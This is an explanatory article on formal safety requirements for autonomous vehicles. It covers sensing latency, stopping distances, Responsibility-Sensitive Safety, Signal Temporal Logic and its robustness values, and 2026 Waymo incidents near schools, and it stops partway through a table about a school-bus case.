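# Formal safety requirements for autonomous vehicles: safety over time and agreement between camera and LiDAR

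## How an autonomous vehicle sees, and what a formal requirement is

A formal safety requirement for an autonomous vehicle is a condition on how the vehicle drives, or on the software that interprets its sensors, written precisely enough that a program can check it against the record of a drive. Many of these requirements are based on the goal "Do not hit pedestrians." Turning that goal into a checkable condition is harder than it looks, because recognition software is usually scored one image at a time, while a collision develops over seconds.

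Suppose the software in a car is right about a pedestrian in 95 out of 100 camera images. That figure isn't enough to tell whether she is safe, because the five errors may be scattered over the time she waits on the pavement or come in a row as she steps off the kerb. Even if the software is right in all 100 images, the car may brake too late. The 95% figure is realistic. For example, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example published by the British standards body BSI, requires correct detection of stop signs in 95% of the images in which one stands within 80 metres of the vehicle.

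### From the sensor to the brakes

The autonomous vehicle whose behaviour is being judged is usually called the ego vehicle. When a woman crosses in front of it, its sensors produce a stream of frames, each a time-stamped camera image or LiDAR scan. LiDAR is a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of 3D points. Perception is the software that turns this data into a list of objects with positions and classes. Typically, a neural network places a box around the woman, assigns the class "pedestrian" and gives that class a confidence score between 0 and 1. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an object classed as a cyclist with a score of 0.57. Such a score matches the real chance of being right only if someone has adjusted it against labelled data.

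Each detection comes from a single frame. To estimate a person's speed and direction, a tracking program links her detections across frames under one identifier. This record is her track. In the self-driving car that *Dataflow Accelerator Architecture for Autonomous Machine Computing* (2021) uses as its example, the tracker also merges detections from radar, cameras and LiDAR. A miss is a frame in which the person is present and visible but the software fails to detect her. Trackers commonly continue a track through a short gap in detections by assuming that the person keeps moving as before.

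Prediction software then extends the track a few seconds ahead, planning software computes a path and speed that avoid her predicted positions, and a controller converts the plan into steering and braking commands. Alongside this chain, some vehicles now run a neural network that computes a trajectory directly from sensor features. *An Exposure-Time-Aligned Primary-Path Architecture for Autonomous-Driving ECUs* (Saito, Hagura and colleagues, 2026) describes a production car computer in which such a network supplies the trajectory in normal driving and the older chain checks it against the route and the traffic rules.

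Each step takes time. He and Shi (2025), in *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured the delays on a full-size vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. The last column shows how far a vehicle travels during the mean delay at 40 mph (64 km/h).

| Step | Mean delay | 95% of readings below | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing sensor data | 91 ms | 127 ms | 1.6 m |
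| Locating the vehicle itself | 31 ms | 67 ms | 0.6 m |
| Perception | 281 ms | 396 ms | 5.0 m |
| Planning | 119 ms | 198 ms | 2.1 m |
| Total | 522 ms | 789 ms | 9.3 m |

Their breakdown does not list prediction separately, and the total excludes the sensor's capture time and the brakes' response time. About 369 ms of the total went into passing data between programs rather than computing. Saito and colleagues report a faster time with a tighter design, averaging 296 ms from camera shutter to finished plan, but they measured it in controlled scenarios and give no proven upper limit.

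There is also the wait for the next frame. Liu, Wang and Zhao (2023), in *COLA*, write a car's reaction time as a sum:

t_reaction = t_sensor + t_module + t_bubble

Here t_sensor is the time from the event to the next frame (up to 33 ms for a camera at 30 frames per second), t_module is the running time of all the programs together, and t_bubble is the time a frame spends queuing because a program is still busy with an earlier one. To find out how much delay a car can tolerate, Liu and colleagues delayed the control command by increasing amounts until the car crashed. The limit was 411 ms at 35 km/h, 10 metres behind a car that suddenly braked. It was 160 ms at 25 km/h, when a road user emerged from occlusion (being hidden from the sensor behind another object) 3.9 metres ahead. The Autoware vehicle's average is over both limits, although the comparison is only rough because the cars are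 different.

Extra delay seems to degrade driving abruptly. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that driving networks with up to 100 ms of added delay completed more than 91% of their routes, but with 200 ms they collided on at least 83%. *Enabling Level-4 Autonomous Driving on a Single $1k Off-the-Shelf Card* (2021) describes a controller that has to issue a command every 10 ms, even when perception runs late and the command must be based on old data.

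### What a camera and a LiDAR measure

A camera records the colour and brightness of light in a grid of pixels, which is often enough to distinguish a pedestrian from a cyclist or a red light from a green one. A single image does not measure distance directly, so software has to infer it. A LiDAR measures distance by sending out a laser pulse and timing the echo. An echo after 200 nanoseconds means the surface is 30 metres away. Each echo produces a point that records little more than its position in three dimensions and the echo's strength, so a person and a post of similar size can produce much the same few points.

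*nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) describes a public dataset of 1,000 twenty-second scenes from Boston and Singapore, recorded at typical sensor rates. Each car had six cameras running at 12 frames per second and one spinning LiDAR running at 20 scans per second, with 32 beams, a range of up to 70 metres and an accuracy of 2 centimetres. Because the rates differ, camera frames and LiDAR scans do not pair one to one. Each scan also takes 50 ms, the time of one full rotation. Caesar and colleagues trigger each camera when the laser sweeps past the middle of its field of view, and timestamp each scan at the end of the rotation.

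A camera depends on outside light, so it works poorly in the dark, and a low sun or oncoming headlights can wash out the part of the image that contains a pedestrian. A LiDAR emits its own light and works at night, but raindrops scatter its pulses, and a dark coat may reflect too little of a pulse to register. Its points also get sparser with distance. If the 32 LiDAR beams used for the nuScenes dataset are spaced evenly across their 40-degree vertical view, neighbouring beams are about 1.1 metres apart at a distance of 50 metres, and only one or two of them hit a standing adult. Newer equipment greatly reduces this problem. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents a dataset recorded with seven LiDAR units, which has about 900,000 points per frame, compared with about 35,000 in nuScenes, and includes returns from beyond 250 metres.

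Neither sensor provides ground truth, the real positions and classes of the objects in the scene. Ground truth is available in a simulator because the simulator generates the scene. For a real drive, people have to label the recording afterwards, and their labels are imperfect. The nuScenes annotators labelled two moments per second, one for every ten LiDAR scans, and only objects that at least one LiDAR or radar point had touched, so a person who appears only in the camera image can be missing from the labels. Hekmatnejad and colleagues ran their checks on the human labels of public driving datasets and found inconsistencies there too.

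### Monitoring, testing and proving

A drive leaves behind a trace, the time-stamped sequence of states or observations that it produces. A formal requirement sorts all possible traces into those that satisfy it and those that violate it. Here is a small one. Let v(t) be the car's speed at time t and d(t) its distance from the nearest person:

at every time t in the trace, if v(t) > 0, then d(t) ≥ 1 metre.

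This is a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens. Researchers usually write these requirements in a temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "until".

A monitor is a program that checks a trace against the requirement, during the drive or afterwards. If the log of a moving car gives distances of 1.4, 1.1 and 0.9 metres, the monitor reports a violation at the third entry. The result applies only to that drive and depends on what the log contains. On the road, d(t) is an estimate from perception. If perception misses the woman, her distance never enters the trace, and the monitor raises no alarm even if the car passes half a metre from her.

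In a test, engineers choose a situation, let the car drive through it and check the resulting trace. Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia (2021), in *Safety in Autonomous Driving*, describe tests with a pedestrian who hesitates halfway across the street. They varied details such as when she sets off and how long she hesitates, simulated more than 1,000 runs and found several dozen violations. They then repeated a selection on a test track with a real vehicle and a robotic dummy, which produced several unsafe runs and one collision. Tests like these are good at exposing faults, but even a thousand runs without a violation would not have guaranteed that the next one was safe.

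A proof covers every trace that meets its assumptions, including those nobody has driven. Assume that the car never exceeds v = 10 m/s, that it starts braking within ρ = 0.6 s of first detecting a person, that it then slows by at least a = 5 m/s², and that the person stands still. The distance it needs to stop is at most

vρ + v²/(2a) = 6 + 10 = 16 metres.

If the first detection always comes at 17 metres or more, the car stops with a metre to spare and the rule holds. This result depends on the assumed delay and detection distance. A delay of 0.6 s is generous compared with the average for He and Shi's vehicle, but one reading in twenty was above 0.789 s. With a delay of 0.789 s, the car would still be moving at about 3 m/s when it reached the person. The detection distance is a bigger worry because the example had to assume it rather than derive it. Fremont and colleagues state that existing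 proof methods do not scale to systems with complex learned perception.

### Requirements on behaviour and requirements on perception

The one-metre rule constrains behaviour, meaning where the car is and how fast it moves, whatever its software has detected. The 95% rule for stop signs constrains perception and does not specify how the car should drive. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) contains both kinds of requirement for a pedestrian emergency brake built for a simulator. The behaviour requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. "Only if" matters because braking hard unnecessarily can also cause a fatal crash. A list of perception requirements supports this behaviour requirement. The software must identify pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy and place them within 50 centimetres of their true position. In 99% of all sequences of five consecutive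 images, taken at ten images per second, it may miss a pedestrian in at most one image.

A system can meet the perception rule about sequences and still hit someone. If the software misses a pedestrian in five consecutive images, seven of the overlapping five-image sequences break the limit, so one such run of misses in about 70 seconds of video stays within the 1% allowance. The run lasts half a second, during which a car at SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h travels nearly 10 metres. In SMIRK's own simulated test data, only 0.24% of the sequences broke the limit. A crash can also happen without any misses. The software may detect the woman in every frame but plan too late, or wrongly predict that she will stop at the kerb.

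Perception errors can also be harmless. *The missing link* (2021) points out that failing to detect a vehicle may be hazardous close by and harmless far away. Some of the detections that SMIRK's evaluation counted as errors were boxes of the wrong size around real pedestrians, and braking for them would have been correct. *Perception Simplex* (2022) goes further and argues that a car can avoid a collision without knowing an obstacle's class. It needs only the obstacle's distance, within known error bounds, and the line on the road that it must not cross. This is convincing for an obstacle already in the car's path, but less so for one about to enter it, because the expected movement depends on the class. In the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, according to Hekmatnejad and colleagues, the sensors had detected the pedestrian but the software never reached a stable classification of her.

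Engineers therefore have to derive perception requirements from behaviour requirements, which means making assumptions about everything in between. Hawkins starts from a tolerable number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles and uses the number of signs the car will meet to convert it into a tolerable chance of missing any one of them. That chance is then converted into the share of frames in which the car must detect the sign, using the frame rate and the number of detections the decision software needs before it acts. The 80 metres come from the car's top speed and its worst braking on a bad road. If the decision software or the speed changes, 95% may be too low or stricter than necessary.

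*Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) expresses the link between the two kinds of requirement in symbols. Let L be the true distance to the object ahead and D the distance that perception reports. The car brakes once D falls below a threshold c, and below a true distance b it can no longer stop in time. A collision becomes unavoidable when L drops below b before D has dropped below c. A single accurate frame while L is between c and b can therefore prevent the collision, but accurate frames before L reaches c don't help because the distances they report are too large to trigger braking.

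## Why a safe frame does not make a safe drive

The distance b in the last calculation marks the point where the car no longer has room to stop. A car that has just passed that point has not hit anyone, and its camera may keep recording clear road in front of the bumper for another second. A program that checks each frame for a collision would pass all of those frames. A useful requirement therefore has to apply to the whole trace and account for where each state can lead.

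### Safety and liveness

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, distinguished safety properties from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the distinction a mathematical form by treating a property P as a set of infinite traces, the ones that satisfy it. P is a safety property if every violation has a finite bad beginning:

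for every trace σ outside P, some finite beginning of σ has no continuation inside P.

The one-metre rule fits this definition. Once a moving car has come within 0.9 metres of someone, nothing it does later can undo the violation, so a monitor can report it while the car is still driving.

A car that never leaves its parking space also satisfies the one-metre rule. To exclude it, engineers need a requirement such as "the car eventually moves off". This is a liveness property, because any finite beginning of a drive can be continued in a way that satisfies it. A car that has stood at the kerb for an hour may still set off in the next minute, so a monitor can never report a violation. In practice, engineers can solve this by adding a deadline. "The car moves off within 60 seconds of the road becoming clear" is a safety property, because a monitor can detect any violation once the 60 seconds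 are up. Temporal logic has operators for such deadlines.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. "Reach the school without hitting anyone" splits into never hitting anyone (safety) and eventually arriving (liveness), and most of the difficulty lies in achieving both. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a single set of driving rules meant to achieve both. They want the rules to be sound but still allow useful driving. They write that a car that refused every position in which another driver could hit it would end up "staying in the parking lot".

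### Collision-free states that lead to a collision

Judging a drive frame by frame can miss a collision that is already unavoidable, because brakes and tyres can change a car's speed only so fast. The car in the earlier braking example needs 10 metres to stop from 10 m/s, even if its brakes act at once. If it is travelling at that speed 8 metres from a person standing in a lane too narrow for a swerve, it will hit the person 1.1 seconds later at about 4.5 m/s, even with immediate braking. In that time, a camera running at 30 frames per second records about 33 frames, none of which shows a collision.

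In *Inevitable Collision States*, Fraichard and Asama (2004) named such situations. An inevitable collision state is one from which every manoeuvre open to the vehicle eventually ends in a collision. Whether a state is inevitable in this sense depends partly on the car's speed and brakes, and partly on how everyone else moves. If the person in the example steps back onto the pavement in time, 8 metres is enough. Computing the set of inevitable collision states therefore requires first choosing a model of how other people move.

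A requirement that forbids only collisions in the current frame permits inevitable collision states, and a car that enters one will eventually collide whatever it does. So the requirement has to confine the car to states from which it can still avoid every future collision. Looking a fixed time ahead isn't enough either. A planned path may be free of collisions for the next two seconds and end at 10 m/s, 8 metres from a wall. One common remedy is to let the car start a manoeuvre only if both the manoeuvre and a stop after it would be free of collisions.

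### Staying inside a safe set

A set of states is forward invariant if a car that starts inside it stays inside it from then on. If the set also contains no collisions, the car doesn't have to examine its whole future. It only has to make sure that its present action keeps it in the set. For a car approaching a standing person at distance d and speed v, with strongest braking a, the set consists of the states in which

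h(d, v) = d − v²/(2a) ≥ 0.

The quantity h is the distance that would be left over after an immediate full stop. When h reaches zero, full braking shortens the remaining distance and the required stopping distance at the same rate, so h stays at zero until the car stands still. Any gentler braking makes h negative. (For a one-metre clearance, subtract another metre from h.)

A control barrier function turns this into a limit on each command. The function h qualifies if the car can always choose an acceleration that satisfies

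dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive constant. The closer h is to zero, the more slowly it may shrink, so h(t) is always at least h(0)e^(−γt) and never becomes negative. For the car and the standing person, the condition works out as an upper limit on the acceleration u:

u ≤ a(γh/v − 1).

With v = 10 m/s, a = 5 m/s² and γ = 1 per second, the car may accelerate at up to 5 m/s² at 30 metres. At 20 metres it may no longer accelerate, at 16 metres it must brake at 2 m/s² or more, and at 10 metres it must brake fully. A program can filter the planned acceleration, passing it on if it is below the limit and otherwise substituting the closest permitted value.

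Finding a suitable h is the hard part. Using the distance alone, h = d, does not work, because braking changes the speed first and the distance only afterwards. At 8 metres, the condition would require a car travelling at 10 m/s to slow to 8 m/s instantly, which is impossible. A usable h has to include the stopping distance, the reaction delay and some bound on how other road users move. It also needs correctly measured distances, and during a run of missed detections the filter has no distance to act on.

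### The minimum distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

RSS has a formula for one common case, a car following another in the same lane. Let v_r and v_f be the speeds of the rear and front cars. The rear car has a response time ρ, during which it accelerates at no more than a_accel, and afterwards it brakes at b_min or harder. The front car never brakes harder than b_max. The smallest safe gap is then

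d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a_accel ρ² + (v_r + a_accel ρ)²/(2 b_min) − v_f²/(2 b_max),

or zero if this comes out negative. The table works it out for two cars at 15 m/s (34 mph), with assumed values of ρ = 0.5 s, a_accel = 2 m/s², b_min = 5 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s².

| Term | What it covers | Value |
|---|---|---|
| v_r ρ | Distance during the response time at the present speed | 7.5 m |
| ½ a_accel ρ² | Extra distance if the rear car is accelerating at that moment | 0.3 m |
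| (v_r + a_accel ρ)²/(2 b_min) | Braking distance from the 16 m/s it has then reached | 25.6 m |
| −v_f²/(2 b_max) | Distance the front car still covers while braking | −14.1 m |
| d_min | Smallest safe gap | 19.3 m |

The formula compares only the places where the two cars stop. That is enough when the front car brakes harder than the rear car, meaning b_max is larger than b_min. After their speeds become equal, the front car is the slower one, so the gap shrinks until both cars have stopped. The smallest gap is therefore at the start or the end. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest a higher b_min for automated cars, which can brake more effectively than human drivers. But a b_min above b_max requires a different formula, because the gap can then be smallest partway through.

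When the gap falls below d_min, the situation is dangerous and the rear car must make what RSS calls the proper response. It accelerates at no more than a_accel during the response time, then brakes at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops first, it must stay stopped until the situation is safe. The proof that such a car never hits the one in front is by induction over the drive, which starts in a safe situation. Any collision must come after a dangerous moment. From the first such moment, the proper response keeps the cars apart until the gap is safe or the rear car has stopped, and the argument then repeats. The gap may be smaller than d_min while the car brakes, but the car can still stop in time throughout, so the induction is another way to prove forward invariance.

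*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes each RSS rule as a condition P and a response α, where P must guarantee that carrying out α is safe. This suits a design in which a complex driving system controls the car while P holds, and a simple controller takes over to carry out α when P fails. The safety proof then has to cover only the simple controller and the switch, so the complex system can contain neural networks that nobody knows how to verify.

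Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues apply the same idea to pedestrians with different numbers. With a delay of 0.5 s and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², a person standing in a residential street can move 50 centimetres before she stops again. A car must drive so that its proper response keeps it outside a circle of that radius around her.

### What can happen between two frames

So far we have treated the distance as known at every moment, but the car gets a new value only once per frame. The gaps between frames limit both how well we can judge whether a drive was safe and how quickly the car can react.

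Take judging first. Continuous safety is safety at every moment of a drive, including the moments between frames. Suppose the log contains distances d₁ and d₂ in two consecutive frames a time Δ apart, and the car and the person approach or separate at no more than V. At any moment in between, the distance is at least

(d₁ + d₂ − VΔ)/2.

If the car drives at 10 m/s and the person runs at up to 3 m/s, the distance between them changes at no more than V = 13 m/s. With 20 LiDAR scans per second, logged distances of 1.4 and 1.1 metres in consecutive frames guarantee only 0.93 metres between scans, so the one-metre rule may have failed although both frames satisfy it. If the distance is at least 1 + VΔ/2 metres in every frame, where Δ is the time between frames, it is at least 1 metre at every moment. The margin VΔ/2 is 33 centimetres at 20 scans per second. For ground truth labelled twice a second,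 as in nuScenes, it is 3.25 metres, which makes such labels a poor basis for checking a one-metre rule. The bound is somewhat pessimistic because it allows people and cars to reverse direction instantly. It also covers only people who appear in both frames, so it does not cover somebody hidden behind a van.

The response time ρ must cover both the wait for the next frame and the processing time. During this delay the car keeps following its last command, which may have been to accelerate, so the formula includes a_accel. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) verifies RSS in a logic built for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous movement. In its model, a controller picks an acceleration and a differential equation describes how the cars move until the next decision, so the theorem covers every instant between decisions.

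The theorem still depends on the real delay never exceeding ρ. The delay in He and Shi's vehicle was at most 0.789 s in 95% of cases. Setting ρ to that value raises the gap in the worked example from 19.3 to 25.9 metres, and the delay would still exceed ρ in the other 5% of cases.

### The Santa Monica crash

On 23 January 2026 a driverless Waymo taxi struck a 9-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives the preliminary facts in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Five cars were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and a Chevrolet Suburban. The taxi, which had no passengers, was travelling at 17 mph. It braked, but the area near its right headlight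 hit her. She reported minor injuries. The day was clear and the road was dry. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph limit had ended only about 12 metres earlier.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that its system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed the car to under 6 mph before contact. It adds that, according to Waymo's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB's account confirms the 17 mph and the braking but does not give a contact speed.

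If Waymo's account is right, the car's perception system worked correctly. Every frame showed an empty lane until the girl came out from between the cars, but the car may already have been in an inevitable collision state, given what she was about to do. A car's safe speed depends on how close ahead a person might appear. The next table assumes a delay of 0.5 s and braking of 6 m/s², which are illustrative values, not Waymo's.

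| Distance at which a person may appear | Highest speed that still allows a stop | Time to drive 100 m |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 6 mph | 36 s |
| 5 m | 12 mph | 19 s |
| 8.6 m | 17 mph | 13 s |
| 16 m | 25 mph | 9 s |

The NTSB has not published the distance at which the girl came into view, but Waymo's figures imply that, whatever that distance was, a car doing 15 mph with the same delay and brakes would have stopped before it reached her. Under steady braking, the square of the speed falls in proportion to the distance covered. With speeds in mph, slowing from 17 to 6 reduces the square by 17² − 6² = 253, while stopping from 15 requires a reduction of only 15² = 225. This calculation relies on a contact speed that only Waymo has reported, and the speed limit there was 25 mph, but it suggests how much a small difference in approach speed can matter. Riggs, a University of San Francisco academic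 quoted in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, said that the collision would have been far more severe at a higher speed.

Waymo's comparison with a human driver seems to hold the approach speed fixed, in which case it compares only reactions. If both brake at 6 m/s², an impact at 14 mph instead of 6 mph means that the human starts to brake about a third of a second later. The car's faster reaction is an advantage, but a careful driver who saw children getting out of a queue of cars might have been going slower to begin with.

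The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation on 28 January that concerns this earlier moment. In its opening notice, *ODI Resume* (2026), NHTSA asks whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time. According to the notice, the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, which differs from the NTSB's later description based on video. NHTSA has also asked Waymo how its cars classify school zones, children and groups of children. Police said the girl had crossed away from the crosswalk and the crossing guard, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. As of September 2026, the NTSB had not named a probable cause.

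RSS does not settle the question either. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let a car assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked vehicle will not step into its path. Once she is visible, the car has to respond properly. According to Waymo, the taxi did that, so under this assumption it would probably not be responsible under RSS. But RSS also allows the assumed speeds of hidden road users to vary by location, and it gives pedestrians priority on residential streets. Assuming a higher speed for hidden children outside a school would produce a rule that forbids driving at 17 mph there.

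### Who chooses the assumptions

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that no car can guarantee never to hit anyone. They call an action absolutely safe if no accident can ever follow it. Their example is a car on a motorway with other cars on every side. If one of them swerves into it, it cannot avoid a collision, so no action in that position is absolutely safe.

One approach is to make the safety guarantee conditional. If the front car never brakes harder than b_max and never reverses, a rear car that responds properly will not hit it. If all road users follow the full set of rules, there are no collisions. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) describes the aim as breaking safety down into concrete, checkable conditions, with collision avoidance as a mathematical theorem. The theorem needs constraints on everyone involved, as *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware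 Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) points out, and human drivers have not agreed to them. In ordinary traffic, the guarantee is therefore only that the car itself will not break the rules.

The reply is sound, but it depends on the numbers assumed. In the worked example, the rear car follows at 19.3 metres because it assumes that no car brakes harder than 8 m/s². If the front car brakes at 10 m/s², the rear car can hit it at about 5 m/s without breaking any rule.

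Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these values. IEEE 2846-2022, an industry standard on assumptions in safety models for automated driving, lists the kinds of assumption that developers have to make about other road users, such as how hard they may brake or how fast they may move, but it leaves the values open. In the United States, it isn't clear which regulator would set them. In *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026), MacCarthy, a Brookings Institution fellow, explains that federal law deals with vehicles rather than drivers, which leaves the conduct of computerised drivers to the states. Until somebody sets the values, the choice is largely up to the companies, which have an interest in cars that make good progress.

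The choice is also partly social. RSS tries to separate assertive from aggressive driving, and *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) calls these social notions because they depend on what a particular society accepts.

Cautious driving is slower and takes up more road. If the car in the worked example treats the vehicle ahead as though it could stop dead, the gap it needs grows from 19.3 to 33.4 metres. With cars 4.5 metres long, a lane at 15 m/s then carries about 1,430 cars an hour instead of 2,270. In a motorway example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a car at 30 m/s allows for a stationary vehicle hidden in front of the one it is following. Even with strong braking of 10 m/s², it needs a gap of about 45 metres, or 1.5 seconds. They reject this as too defensive because people commonly drive closer. People do, but Britain's Highway Code tells them to leave at least two seconds, so the example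 is better evidence of how people drive than of what gap is safe.

Caution slows a car more on a street lined with parked cars. A car that allows for a child stepping out 2 metres ahead has to pass at 6 mph, and takes about four times as long to cover each 100 metres as it would at the 25 mph limit. Hardly anyone would accept that delay on every street all day. It is easier to justify outside a school during the half hour when children arrive.

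## Stating driving rules in temporal logic

The one-metre rule compares a speed and a distance at each moment, so a program can check a log one entry at a time. Many traffic rules also concern the order and timing of events. A driver who meets a school bus with flashing red lights has to stop and stay stopped until the lights go off. To check that, a program has to store information about earlier events. Temporal logics have operators for such rules. *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Nickovic, 2004) introduced Signal Temporal Logic (STL), a common choice for driving.

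### Always, eventually and until

STL works on signals, which are quantities that change over time, such as the car's speed v or its distance d from a person. A predicate compares a signal with a fixed number, as in v ≤ 6.7, and is true or false at each moment. Three operators extend predicates over time, each with an interval measured from the moment of evaluation. The formulas below use metres and seconds.

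| Operator | Driving sentence | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| always | For the next 30 seconds, the car drives at no more than 15 mph. | always(0 to 30 s) v ≤ 6.7 |
| eventually | The car comes to a standstill within 3 seconds. | eventually(0 to 3 s) v ≤ 0.1 |
| until | The car creeps at walking pace until the person is 5 metres away, which happens within 10 seconds. | v ≤ 1.5 until(0 to 10 s) d ≥ 5 |

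A standstill is v ≤ 0.1 rather than v = 0 because a measured speed is rarely exactly zero. An "until" formula requires the right-hand side to become true at some moment in the interval and the left-hand side to hold from now until that moment. If the person is still 3 metres away after 10 seconds, the formula is false, even if the car crept along the whole time. An operator without an interval applies to the rest of the drive. Formulas can also contain "and", "or", "not" and "if … then", and operators can be nested.

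### The robustness value

A car that passes a person at 1.01 metres and a car that passes at 5 metres both satisfy the one-metre rule. To tell them apart, a monitor can compute a robustness value, a number that says by how much a trace satisfies or violates a formula. Fainekos and Pappas (2009) developed the idea in *Robustness of temporal logic specifications for continuous-time signals*, and Donzé and Maler (2010) worked it out for STL in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*. The value follows from the structure of the formula:

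| Formula | Robustness value at time t |
|---|---|
| x ≥ c | x(t) − c |
| not A | the value of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | the smaller of the two values |
| A or B | the larger of the two values |
| always(a to b) A | the smallest value of A between t + a and t + b |
| eventually(a to b) A | the largest value of A between t + a and t + b |
| A until(a to b) B | for each moment in the interval, take the smaller of B's value then and A's smallest value up to then; the result is the largest of these |

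Suppose the logged clearances d are 4.0, 2.5, 1.2 and 3.0 metres, and the formula is "always d ≥ 1.0". The margins above 1.0 metre are 3.0, 1.5, 0.2 and 2.0 metres. The robustness value of this "always" formula is the smallest margin, 0.2 metres. A trace satisfies the formula if its robustness value is positive and violates it if the value is negative. A value of exactly zero is not enough to tell whether the trace satisfies the formula.

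The value also shows how large the errors in the logged clearances can be without changing the verdict. If every logged clearance is within 0.2 metres of the truth, the car kept at least a metre of clearance at those four moments. The nuScenes LiDAR is accurate enough for this, at 2 centimetres, but SMIRK's perception requirements allow errors of 50 centimetres, which is too much. The 0.2 metres is also far too small to cover the moments between log entries, which need the separate margin worked out earlier, 3.25 metres for readings half a second apart.

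Because the score is a minimum over time, it does not reflect how long the car stayed at its closest distance. A car that stays 1.2 metres from a cyclist for a minute gets the same 0.2 as a car that was that close for an instant. The score also does not depend on how bad the outcome would be. Passing a child at 1.2 metres is much more dangerous at 40 mph than at walking pace, but the clearance formula does not include speed.

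Adding speed to the formula creates another problem, because the minimum and maximum then compare metres with metres per second. The original rule, "if v > 0, then d ≥ 1", is equivalent to "v ≤ 0 or d ≥ 1". For a car that rolls at 0.1 m/s half a metre from someone, the two conditions have robustness values of −0.1 and −0.5. The "or" takes the larger, so the formula's robustness value is −0.1, which is a speed rather than a distance. Engineers therefore have to scale the signals before combining them, and the choice of scale partly determines which violations look serious.

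### Three formulas

In STL, the one-metre rule for every pedestrian is

always (if v > 0, then d ≥ 1),

where d is the distance to the nearest pedestrian. STL formulas refer to a fixed list of signals and have no built-in way to say "every pedestrian", since people come and go. Using the nearest distance gets around this, because a car that keeps a metre from the nearest person keeps a metre from all of them. The trick works only for rules that judge each moment separately. A rule about what the car does after a particular person steps out needs to follow that person.

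The crossing rule says that once a pedestrian enters a crossing, the car stops within a time limit. A first attempt is

always (if a pedestrian enters the crossing, then eventually(0 to 3 s) v ≤ 0.1).

Three seconds is feasible for the car from the earlier braking example, which needs 2.6 s to stop from 10 m/s. But the formula has faults that show up as soon as we try it on awkward cases. A car that stops on top of the crossing satisfies it. A car 200 metres away has to make a pointless emergency stop. A car 4 metres away may be able to stop in time but not in front of the crossing. Let s be the distance from the front bumper to the crossing. A better version is

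always (if a pedestrian enters the crossing while 16 ≤ s ≤ 30, then eventually(0 to 3 s) (v ≤ 0.1 and s ≥ 0)).

The 16 metres are the car's stopping distance, and the 30 metres are how far it travels in 3 seconds. The formula imposes no requirement below 16 metres, so another rule has to limit the speed at which the car approaches the crossing. The robustness value is not much help here because it can never exceed 0.1, whether the car stops after 1 second or after 2.9. For such cases, Donzé and Maler define a second measure of how far the events could shift in time before they changed whether the formula is satisfied.

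The bus rule is that a car which has stopped for a school bus stays stopped while the bus shows its signals. Let "stopped" mean v ≤ 0.1, and let "active" mean that the bus ahead has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. The rule is

always (if stopped and active, then stopped weak-until not active).

The weak form of "until" drops the demand that the right-hand side comes true:

A weak-until B = (A until B) or (always A).

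With the ordinary "until", the formula would require the signals to go off at some point. If the bus broke down with its lights flashing, or the log ended while children were still boarding, a car that had stayed stopped would violate the rule, even though the bus driver controls the signals. The weak form lets the car wait indefinitely. It also makes the rule a safety property, since a monitor can report a violation as soon as the car moves.

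A car that drives past the bus without ever stopping satisfies the bus rule, because "stopped and active" never becomes true. A complete requirement therefore needs a second rule that makes the car stop, built like the crossing rule. Section 545.066 of the Texas Transportation Code includes both parts. It requires drivers to stop and not to proceed until the bus moves off, its driver signals them to go, or the visual signal stops. These conditions are easy to add to the formula with an "or", although recognising a bus driver's wave is much harder.

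### Two drives past a school bus

On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus from the opposite direction as it picked up children on East Oltorf Street. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the stop, and there were no crashes.

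The table applies the bus rule to this sequence, once with the signals as the NTSB describes them from video and once with the agent's answer.

| Event | Stopped | Active (video) | Active (agent's answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
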